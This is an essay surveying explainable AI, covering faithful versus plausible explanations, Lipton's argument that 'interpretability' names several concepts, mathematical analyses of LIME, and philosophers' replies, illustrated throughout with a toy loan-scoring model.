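# Mathematical, Visual, Verbal and Example-Based Explanations of Models, and Lipton's Critique of Interpretability

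## What it means to explain a model's output

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people. Much of it is about explaining why a model produced a particular output, such as a diagnosis or a credit score. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation broadly as evidence, support or reasoning that relates to a system's output or to the process behind it. An explanation can meet this definition even if it is wrong or impossible to follow. Most disputes in the field are about whether explanations are correct and whether their audiences understand them.

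### How a model gets its parameters

Most of these models are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect past cases, each with inputs and a label (the known right answer), and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels reasonably well. The developers then run the model on cases where the answer isn't known yet. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives the example of a bank's loan risk assessor. The inputs are personal data of earlier applicants, such as income, age and home address, and the labels record whether those people repaid on time. Training finds correlations between the two, and the trained system estimates the bank's risk from a new applicant's data.

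Each piece of information that the model receives about a case is a feature. The numbers inside the model that training sets are its parameters. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give the simplest arrangement of the two, the linear model:

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Here the x's are features, the k's are parameters (also called coefficients or weights) and a₀ is a baseline. The sign of a coefficient gives the direction of a feature's influence, and its size gives the strength. But if the features depend on each other, as income and home address probably do, the coefficients no longer reliably show what each feature contributes.

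A toy loan model, with invented numbers, has the same ingredients. It receives three features, each either 0 or 1: A is a missed payment, B is high debt and C is a new account. Its risk score is

f = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB

and it refuses a loan when the score is 0.5 or more. The last term multiplies A by B, so it counts only for people who have both a missed payment and high debt. C appears nowhere in the formula: the model receives it and ignores it. An applicant with A = B = C = 1 scores 0.8, and the model refuses the loan.

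A neural network also turns features into an output using parameters, but far more of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as layers of connected nodes, which people call neurons because the network loosely resembles the brain. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and during training an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. In a network for images, the early layers might come to respond to edges, and deeper layers to combinations of edges, such as faces. Nobody writes these intermediate patterns in by hand. Researchers often call them "features" too, but here the word means only inputs. Large language models are also neural networks, trained largely to predict the next word of a text.

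### Why having every parameter is not enough

Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not usually choose the parameters' final values. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Nothing is literally hidden, though, because the developer can print out every weight.

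Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, ask why a complete description of a network helps so little in understanding it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. These describe it completely, and anyone who has them can compute any intermediate quantity, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog.

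They think the problem is that the trained network does not compress. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. No short list of rules is known to do the same for Go, and a player who has learned only a few rules will still be missing a lot. Much of what an object recogniser needs to know cannot be reduced to a few rules either. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and clowns often hold them, and no one could derive these facts from a general principle. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not interpret the compressed networks either.

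The argument depends on the premise that understanding requires a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording present this as how things seem to practitioners so far, and they leave open that someone will find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, is in effect a search for such a language, and it has made some progress since 2019. Barez and colleagues describe automated methods that extract millions of internal patterns from a single model, and experiments that alter those patterns to see what they cause. But they also report that the resulting accounts are often incomplete. Researchers may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss the others, and most current methods trace only the computation that produces a single word or word fragment. Scale is part of the difficulty. The *International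 AI Safety Report 2026* states that general-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters, with information spread so widely across the neurons that it is hard to isolate the part responsible for any given behaviour.

### How a model works, and what else one can find out

It is easy to explain how the toy loan model works, because the formula is the whole computation. Researchers mostly can't explain a large network this way, so they often settle for other information, such as which inputs an output was most sensitive to. Barez and colleagues stress that knowing which inputs matter does not reveal how the network uses them. Two models with identical outputs may compute them quite differently, one from a robust pattern and the other from a brittle shortcut.

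But the lesser kind of information can be all someone needs. Zednik retells a well-known (and probably apocryphal) story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to distinguish the weather instead. A picture marking the influential pixels would have highlighted the clouds, and a commander who saw it would have known not to rely on the system, even with no idea of what went on inside it.

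Researchers do not use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" consistently. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, report a traditional usage in which "interpretability" means that people can understand a model's inner workings directly, while "explainability" refers to secondary methods for models too complex to understand this way. Many other authors treat the words as synonyms. Lipton argues that interpretability is several concepts, partly in response to this inconsistency.

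Explanations also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they cover. A local explanation covers one output or a small group of similar cases, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The loan formula is a global explanation, and anyone can get a local one from it by putting in one applicant's values. But a correct account of why one applicant was refused may be useless for predicting what happens to the next. Phillips and colleagues note that a global explanation of an opaque model is typically a second, simpler model that only approximates the original.

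### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that the new account was the problem. Many people would believe this, since it is the sort of thing lenders care about, but it is false because the model ignores C. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. They argue that confusing the two is dangerous, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

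An explanation can also be faithful when the model's output is wrong. It then describes how the mistake came about, which is what a developer looking for errors wants to know.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful is hard, and asking people to rate it doesn't help. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon notice that the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers and would perform better, even though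 every highlight is false by design.

Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions underneath them:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model gives similar outputs only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too.
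- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation marks as important should then change the output.

None of these assumptions is safe, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe them without endorsing them. The first conflicts with the observation that identical outputs can come from different computations. The third fails even for the toy loan model, where the 0.4 comes from the missed payment and the high debt together, not from either alone. The problem remains with newer models. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

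We probably can't expect an explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation that is simpler than the model loses information, so the two will differ on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. That seems right, but it leaves open how faithful is enough, which surely depends on what the explanation is for.

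### Who asks, and what they want to know

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable. They distinguish between the people who build the system, those who operate it, those who use its output to make decisions, those affected by the decisions, those whose data it was trained on, and those who audit it. One person can hold several of these roles.

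Zednik describes what each person involved with the bank's loan system would need to know. The teller who types in the application has to know that a date of birth is entered as year, month, day. The back-office employee who decides on the loan has to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk. Engineers need to know the internal variables, because they can change them. An auditor wants to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. The applicant wants to know which facts about their own life led to the refusal, and they couldn't learn that from a list of weights. On this view, opacity is always relative to a person, because a system is opaque to someone who lacks the particular knowledge that would explain its behaviour to them.

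The questions people ask about a model's output also vary. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) uses a list from a study that interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM. Besides "how", "why", "why not" and "what if", the list includes the less common "how to be that" and "how to still be this". A rejected loan applicant might ask "how to be that" to learn what would get them approved, and an approved applicant might ask "how to still be this" to learn what they can change without losing the approval. The same interviews cast some doubt on tidy lists of roles, because people kept adopting viewpoints other than their own.

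Designers can also find out what people want to know by letting them ask questions. In *Information That Matters* (2024), people without AI expertise asked researchers their own questions about algorithmic decision systems. The researchers answered aloud, and the participants then judged whether they would want such a system adopted.

It may be impossible to satisfy everyone at once. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants will game a model they understand too well. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that the formal documentation regulators ask for can get in the way of the simplicity end users want.

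Even one person with one question can get quite different answers, depending on the form of the explanation. The applicant with the missed payment, the high debt and the new account could see from the formula exactly how the first two facts combine, and that the third plays no part. A bar chart could show them at a glance roughly how much each fact matters, once somebody has decided how to divide the 0.4 that two of them share. A sentence ("you missed a payment and your debt is high") would give them a reason they could repeat to a friend, but not tell them how close they had come to approval. A past applicant with equally high debt but no missed payment, who got the loan, would show them what a successful application looked like, but not the rule behind it.

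## Lipton's argument that interpretability is several concepts

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, developed his argument in several texts between 2015 and 2018. He published the first, a blog post titled *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, on the website KDnuggets in April 2015, when he was a doctoral student. In it he questioned the common belief that simple statistical models are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. He turned the post into a workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), and revised it the next year. In 2017 he also wrote a short, more impatient note, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* A reworked version of the workshop paper appeared in two computing magazines, *ACM Queue* and *Communications of the ACM*, in 2018.

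Researchers kept proposing models they called interpretable, usually without defining the word. Lipton reasoned that either everybody agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or there was no agreed definition and the claims were only "quasi-scientific". After looking at the literature, he concluded that there was no agreed definition. People wanted interpretability for different purposes and used the word for quite different properties.

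### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually score a supervised model by comparing its predictions with the right answers on cases kept out of its training. Lipton reasons that if someone also asks for an interpretation, they must want something that this score does not capture. For example, an employer may want a hiring model to pick productive people and also to be ethical and legal, but it is hard to see how anyone would write ethics or legality as a mathematical function. In the 2018 version, Lipton adds that if someone could, developers might build them into the training objective and consider the problem solved.

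He finds five such wants in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Many papers say that interpretability is necessary for trust, and Lipton asks what trust means. If it means confidence that the model performs well, then high enough accuracy should be sufficient, and interpretability would be unnecessary. Trust could also mean feeling at ease, as someone might with a well-understood model even if the understanding served no purpose. Or it could mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong, not just how many. If the model errs only where people also err, handing over control makes the results no worse. But if it fails on cases that people find easy, it may always be worth keeping a person in charge.

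Some researchers interpret models in the hope of learning about causes in the world. Supervised learning finds associations, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, and an unobserved cause could explain any of them. Interpreting the model can suggest hypotheses, but scientists still have to test them.

Transferability is the hope that a model will keep working when conditions change. In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) trained models to predict diagnoses using records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. They found that for some diseases the choice of tests was as predictive as the results. If a hospital used such a model, its staff might start ordering different tests, and the pattern the model relied on would disappear. A better-known example is a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as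 low-risk because they had received more aggressive treatment. People can also change the conditions on purpose. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their credit ratings by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

Informativeness matters when the model only advises and a person decides. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper and is given only the name of one conference. The answer may be right, but she can't combine the advisor's knowledge with her own.

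The last thing people want from interpretability is assurance that decisions are fair and ethical. Courts use predictions of reoffending when they decide whom to detain, and an accuracy score can't show that these predictions don't discriminate by race. The 2016 paper connects this to the European debate over a right to explanation, and adds that people should be able to contest a decision. An explanation would then have to rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and there would have to be a way to change the decision if someone did. Lipton found little published work on this. The 2018 version keeps only a passing remark about contesting a flawed premise.

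### Three senses of transparency

Lipton sorts the proposed properties and methods of interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. He divides transparency into three kinds, according to whether someone understands the whole model, its parts or its training.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The toy loan model is simulatable, since a person can calculate an applicant's score in a few seconds. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks human limits are tight enough that people could disagree only by a few orders of magnitude. By this definition, no type of model is inherently interpretable, because linear models, rule lists and decision trees can always grow too big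 to simulate. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a large model of any of these types.

Lipton also notes that a model can be large even if producing one output takes little work. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions. If each question has two answers, a tree 20 questions deep can have over a million endpoints (2²⁰), but sorting any one case takes only 20 answers. Someone could therefore check any single output by hand without understanding the whole tree.

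A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive meaning. For example, one node of a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. In the toy loan model, the 0.4 is the extra risk from a missed payment and high debt together. Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency as features. Presumably, vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, so without those features vaccination partly stands in for vulnerability.

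Suppose a linear model estimates the weight of the fruit in a crate from the weight of the full crate and the weight of the empty one. The best model subtracts the empty weight from the full weight. The empty weight therefore gets a coefficient of −1, as large in magnitude as the coefficient of the full weight, although on its own it tells you nothing about the fruit. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use minimal examples with this structure to show that a linear model can give an arbitrarily large coefficient to a feature that has no statistical association with the target. People often read a linear model's coefficients as strengths of association, which is wrong in such cases. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its data came about.

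Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. The proof needs some conditions, such as a penalty on large weights when features duplicate each other. The result is reassuring if a system has to retrain itself automatically, but Lipton could offer no such guarantee for deep networks. The KDnuggets post concedes that people outside machine learning rarely mean algorithmic transparency when they ask for interpretability, since they want to know about the model and not the algorithm that produced it.

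### Four types of post hoc explanation

A post hoc explanation is information drawn from a trained model that need not show how the model works. Developers can therefore produce one for an opaque model without giving up any accuracy. Lipton lists four types:

- Text. In one system that he describes, a model chose actions and a second model put the strategy into words, having learned from explanations that human players had given.
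- Visualisation. A developer can plot a network's internal representations so that similar cases lie close together, or alter an image step by step to strengthen the response of chosen nodes. One group who did the latter saw dog faces appear all over the picture, probably because so many of the training images showed animals.
- Local explanation. This includes saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive, and simple models fitted around a single case.
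- Explanation by example. The system reports which other cases are most similar according to the network's internal representation, much as doctors cite case studies in support of a treatment.

The categories in this list overlap. A saliency map is both a picture and a local explanation, so "local" seems to describe how much an explanation covers, while the other three describe its form. Lipton says the line between transparency and post hoc explanation is not absolute, because some post hoc techniques try to uncover what particular parameters do.

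He also applies the scheme to people, who have none of the three kinds of transparency. We are interpretable only to the extent that we give reasons for our decisions afterwards, and for all we know, a separate process produces those reasons. Some critics infer that it's unfair to demand explanations from machines when humans can't give them either. In the 2017 note, Lipton replies that this goes too far. For example, everyone speaking at the conference he was addressing could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected that to lead to a trip to California. He adds that people who deny that humans can explain their actions still ask others to explain theirs.

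### Do several senses make several concepts?

Five wants and a handful of methods do not by themselves show that interpretability is several concepts. People want clean water for drinking, brewing and dialysis, and they get it by boiling, filtering or distilling, but they might all be after the same property. Lipton himself says that all five wants arise where accuracy scores fall short, which gives them something in common.

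The 2017 note contains a better argument. Lipton asks whether a linear model is interpretable. He answers that it is in the sense of being simple, that it may be in the sense of giving verbal explanations, with help from post hoc techniques, and that it is not in the sense of explaining what it depends on in the world. He says the answers for a human decision-maker are "nearly opposite". If two senses of a word rank the same things in opposite orders, they cannot both be measures of a single quantity.

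Lipton doesn't draw up a full comparison, but his definitions and remarks support roughly this one:

| | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency | Post hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear model with a few plain features | High | High, though the weights can mislead | High | Moderate: easy to put in a sentence, but no learned representation to show |
| Very large linear model with engineered features | Low | Low | High | Low: a short summary omits most of the evidence |
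| Deep network on raw inputs | Low | Mixed: plain inputs, obscure parameters | Low | High: learned representations to plot, describe or search for similar cases |
| Human | None | None | None | High: gives reasons readily |

"High" in the last column means that there is plenty to offer, not that it is faithful.

The sparse linear model does better than the human in every column except the last, where the human does better. The very large linear model does better than the deep network on algorithmic transparency but worse on post hoc explanation. Two senses of transparency can also rank models differently. A compact network may be easier to work through than a linear model with a million features, but only the linear model comes with a proof about its training.

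Even these reversals don't quite prove that there are several concepts, because interpretability could be a single concept with several dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, discuss words such as "healthy", which depend on several underlying dimensions. If one person has a strong heart and bad joints, and another the reverse, the two dimensions rank them in opposite orders, but we don't normally conclude that "healthy" has several meanings. On a rival view, such adjectives do have several meanings. A "large" city, for example, can be one with many people or one that covers a lot of ground. D'Ambrosio and Hedden answer that we can also use "large" in a way that depends on both at once.

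If so, there has to be some way of combining the dimensions into an overall verdict. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think there will often be more than one acceptable way, which makes many unqualified comparisons vague. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, add that the dimensions may not share a type of scale. This looks like a difficulty for interpretability. The time it takes to work through a model is measured in minutes, so one model can take twice as long as another. But a proof that training converges either exists or doesn't, and perhaps post hoc explanations can only be ranked by usefulness. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that some plausible conditions on combining different types of scale can't all hold together. They argue that such concepts can still have an overall ranking, though they don't propose a particular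 method of combining the dimensions.

For Lipton's practical advice it makes little difference who is right. Suppose somebody says that a deep network is less interpretable than a very large linear model. Whether the word has several meanings or one vague meaning, they haven't said anything definite until they name a sense or say how they weigh the dimensions. But the multidimensional reading does allow exceptions. In the table, the sparse linear model does at least as well as the very large one in every column, so it is more interpretable on any sensible weighting, and there is no need to pick a definition first. Lipton's statement that any claim must fix a specific definition to be meaningful is therefore slightly too strong. (Philosophers have since proposed everything from unifying the concept to dropping the word.)

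### Linear models and deep networks

The best known of Lipton's four conclusions is that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models have better algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have too many features, and decomposability when developers have heavily engineered the features by hand from the raw data. The KDnuggets post gives the example of genetic data, where a model may have a million features with the evidence spread across all of them. A sentence naming the two or three largest contributions would not faithfully describe what the model did.

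This matters because, Lipton argues, linear models often can't stay small and still compete with deep networks. His example is the intensive care study, where the task is to predict 128 diagnoses from 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose. Lipton and colleagues compared logistic regression, a linear model whose score is converted to a probability, with a recurrent neural network, which reads the measurements hour by hour. They scored both by AUC, here the probability that a correct diagnosis gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Scoring each diagnosis only by how common it is gives 0.713. The best logistic regression on raw inputs reached 0.824. Lipton and colleagues then computed 1,040 features, made up of 12 summary statistics and 8 features about missing data for each measurement over four windows of time. With these, logistic regression reached 0.847. The network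 reached 0.873 using only the hourly measurements and a marker for each missing value.

This is weaker support than Lipton suggests. Many of the engineered features can be described plainly, such as the lowest heart rate in the first 12 hours, and Lipton and colleagues say they tried to keep the missing-data features intuitive. But there are so many features that the model has separate weights for the mean, the median, the minimum and two percentiles of the same measurement, and nobody could say what one of those weights means by itself. The model is clearly no longer simulatable, but it has only partly lost decomposability. The network is decomposable only in its inputs, while Lipton's definition also covers parameters and calculations. The KDnuggets post describes the choice more accurately, as one between simple models with obscure features and obscure models with simple features.

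The conclusion still holds, because neither model is more interpretable in every sense. Data from one hospital can't establish how often linear models need this sort of engineering to compete. Lipton also grants that linear models have the better record in studying the natural world, although he knows of no theoretical reason why they should.

### Saying what "interpretable" means

People who claim a model is interpretable should therefore say in what sense. If they mean that it is transparent in some sense, Lipton says, they can show this directly. If they offer post hoc explanations, they should state what the explanations are for and give evidence that they achieve it. For example, a bank that claims its refusal letters help applicants get approved next time could check whether applicants who follow the letters' advice do better than those who got no advice. If the bank says only that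 the letters make its model interpretable, it's unclear what evidence could count against that claim.

A decade later, most researchers still don't do this. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, using a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about each. They found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined an objective for explanations and only 11% included a study with users. The language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 22 of 25 spot checks, so the figures are approximate. The 11% for definitions probably also understates how many papers meet Lipton's standard, since he asks for a specific definition, not necessarily a formal one.

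Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty said they had wanted to increase trust, the aim Lipton had found unclear. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 reported that the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. They may well be right, but it is hard to know, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

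### The cost of transparency, and explanations that please

Transparency can also conflict with other aims. Doctors may come to trust a transparent model sooner, but insisting on one would leave patients worse off if an opaque model would do more for their health. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy an institutional bias against new methods. He adds that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match people on complex tasks. The KDnuggets post argues, much as Lillicrap and Kording do, that people often turn to machine learning precisely because simple rules did not work.

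All this assumes that transparent models are less accurate, which is true only in some cases. Haufe and colleagues object to the trade-off for a different reason. If nobody can interpret a simple model without knowing how its data arose, choosing the simple model may improve understanding less than people think.

Lipton also concludes that post hoc explanations can mislead, especially if developers optimise them to satisfy people's subjective demands. Suppose the bank tries several kinds of explanation on refused applicants and keeps the kind they rate highest. Applicants might well prefer the false story about the new account because it doesn't reflect badly on them, and the bank would then start giving it. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because the bank is choosing explanations that applicants find plausible and nothing in the process keeps them faithful. The system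 that learned to imitate human players' explanations has the same weakness, since its training rewarded resemblance to what people had said.

Lipton thinks people already behave this way. Journalists and social scientists have found that when admissions officers credit "leadership" or "originality", these words often disguise racial or gender discrimination. He worries that developers who want acceptance for machine learning will reproduce this behaviour on a much larger scale.

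### What the 2018 version adds

In the 2018 version, Lipton complains that researchers specify that an explanation is verbal but not what would make it correct. Some researchers avoid the issue by asking people which explanations they prefer, which invites the problem just described. He says pictures also lack a rigorous standard of correctness.

The magazine text is also more critical of local linear surrogates, which are simple models fitted to imitate another model near one input. The best-known method for making them, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes many altered copies of the input, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a linear model to the results. Unlike a saliency map, LIME works even on models that have no gradient (the rates at which the output changes as each feature increases slightly). But Lipton observes that people mostly use LIME on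 models that have a gradient, and he finds it unclear what they get apart from "a noisy estimate of the gradient".

Later mathematical work partly supports him. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to its gradient, though with badly chosen settings the method can miss important features. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a simplified LIME for continuous features, which alters each feature independently by normally distributed random amounts with variance σ². Given enough altered copies a, the coefficient for feature i approaches

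cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

and they proved that this equals the average gradient over the same neighbourhood. For the loan formula, if A and B could take fractional values, the surrogate around the refused applicant would have coefficients of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for the missed payment, 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 for high debt, and 0 for the new account. These are exactly the gradient.

The phrase "noisy estimate" is a bit unfair, because an average of gradients can be more informative than the gradient at one point, which may fluctuate sharply between neighbouring inputs. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the averaged explanation changes only gradually as the input changes, if the model's gradient is bounded. But anyone with access to the gradients could average them directly, which needed fewer samples in their experiments. A surrogate of this kind therefore seems to add little except convenience for a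 neural network.

The explanation also depends on choices that are hard to justify. When LIME explains an image, it first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and Lipton suspected that the explanation would depend heavily on this division. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the bright shape lies across p superpixels, each of them gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), which is 1 if the shape falls within a single patch but only 1/4 if it falls across three. LIME still highlights the right places, which Garreau and Mardaoui find reassuring, but the coefficients depend on how the picture is divided. Lipton asks who can say which settings are correct if nobody has defined the objective. Haufe and colleagues likewise complain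 that LIME's inventors never specified which features it ought to highlight, so in effect the algorithm defines its own right answer.

### The scope of the argument

Lipton mainly considers supervised learning because he started from the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. He leaves out most Bayesian methods and mentions reinforcement learning mostly as a direction for future work. A reinforcement learning system learns by acting and receiving rewards. It can learn what its actions cause, which would help with causality. But it needs a reward expressed as a single number, so it would not help with fairness, where people struggle to define success precisely.

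Some of Lipton's examples are dated. In the 2017 note, he imagines that people might demand a lending system that understands what a loan is and what it means to pay one off, and he says that no interpretation technique could make a supervised model meet that demand. Today a large language model can explain loans to a customer well. He also describes text explanations as the work of two models, one that makes the prediction and another that writes the explanation, but a language model can do both. His worry about plausible but unfaithful explanations still applies, because a language model may produce an answer and its later explanation by different processes.

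## Replies to Lipton: drop the word, unify it or define it formally

### Pursuing the ends directly

Lipton wanted people to say what they mean by "interpretable", but the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that the word is worth keeping. In *Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020), she argues that "interpretability" and its relatives have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. This makes proposed definitions hard to assess. If someone formally defines interpretability as having few features, nobody can check whether the definition captures the concept, because there is no adequate account of the concept to compare it with.

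Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. Interpreting the model is only one way to get these, and researchers who describe the lack of an interpretation as the problem tend to overlook the others. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its loan model treats foreign-born applicants unfairly. It could compare their refusal rate with that of other applicants who have similar finances, without knowing anything about the model's parameters.

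Sometimes an interpretation doesn't help because it explains what caused an output, not what justifies it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave some answer, responds with "an account of how their neurons are firing". The loan formula shows exactly how the inputs produce a score of 0.8, but not whether the bank should treat the combination of a missed payment and high debt so severely.

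Krishnan's conclusion in *Against Interpretability* is weaker than the title suggests. She recommends restating discussions in terms of ends where possible and, in another passage that Pedeferri quotes, denies having made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, think that even this conclusion is premature. Understanding may have value in itself, and even if it doesn't, interpretability may still be an all-purpose means, like money. They are cautious about the first claim because scientists try to understand only phenomena worth studying, and a bank's loan model probably isn't one. A model of tumours might matter because it helps us understand tumours, but it's unclear whether we have to understand the model first. Beisbart and Räz report Emily Sullivan's argument that scientists can learn about melanoma from a network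 they understand poorly, provided they have good evidence of how the network relates to the disease.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the comparison with money. That comparison is most convincing when people don't know what they are looking for. Without a picture highlighting the clouds, the commander in Zednik's tank story would have had little reason to test the network on friendly tanks in cloudy weather. The bank's test for discrimination has the same limit, because the bank will compare only the groups it thinks of.

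But money is useful for many purposes because the same money can buy many different things. If Lipton is right, interpretability is several different properties, each useful for different purposes. A proof that training converges, for example, doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her. So Krishnan's advice to start from the goal is still good, even if interpretability often turns out to be the best means.

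### Interpretation as something people do to an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, want to keep the word "interpretability" and give it a single meaning. They think much of the confusion comes from treating explanation, understanding and interpretation as the same thing. Philosophers of science have studied explanation since the 1940s, and Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks already satisfy four of the best-known accounts. On the oldest, people explain an event by deducing it from a law and some observations. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet close. On the other three, people explain an event by citing a statistical law that makes it probable, by tracing the causal processes that led to it, or by describing the parts and activities of a mechanism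 that produces it.

Erasmus and colleagues apply these accounts to a network that sorts mammograms by breast density. A deductive explanation of one classification would list the architecture, all the weights and the numbers that encode the image, add the rule that the network picks the most probable class, and derive the class from these. Nobody could take in such an explanation, but the deduction would be valid however many weights it included. They conclude that complex networks are just as explainable as simple ones, but harder to understand, because understanding depends on the person as well as on the explanation.

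Interpretation, on this view, is what people do to an explanation to get another one that is easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations in three ways:

- **Total or partial.** An explanation consists of something to be explained, something that explains it, and a process (such as deduction) that connects them. A total interpretation changes all of these. If an explanation mentions a variable v throughout, and someone finds out that v stands for white tissue on the scan, they can replace it everywhere. A partial interpretation might keep the facts and the conclusion but find a shorter proof.
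- **Global or local.** An interpretation is local if it explains only some of what the original explained. If a network has learned to output the absolute value |x| of its input, then the simpler formula x is enough for positive inputs. In the loan model, 0.1 + 0.2A is enough for everyone without high debt.
- **Approximative or isomorphic.** An approximative interpretation replaces the model with another whose outputs are similar. For instance, 0.4A + 0.3B is within 0.1 of the loan score for every applicant. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the model's behaviour and changes only the form, as a table of the four possible loan scores would.

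These distinctions are useful even if one rejects the theory behind them. They show that "local" is a comparison between two explanations, and that a method can be both local and approximative, as LIME is. But they don't identify what makes an explanation easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues point out that someone can understand an English sentence but not its exact equivalent in another language. They leave it to psychology and other fields to find out what people understand, and without those findings, nobody can tell whether an interpretation has succeeded.

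Yunus Prasetya, another philosopher, replied in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022) that they had left out an influential account of explanation. According to unificationists, people explain things by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. On this account complexity does matter, and Prasetya concludes that neural networks are not explainable in this sense. Although one could object that a network's weights unify something, since the same weights yield every output, they are millions of separate numbers, which is roughly why Lillicrap and Kording felt that nobody understands a trained network.

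Erasmus and colleagues accept that there are several kinds of explanation, so they could grant the point and say that networks are still explainable in the other four ways. But the same network would then be "explainable" in some senses and not in others, which is what Lipton said about "interpretable".

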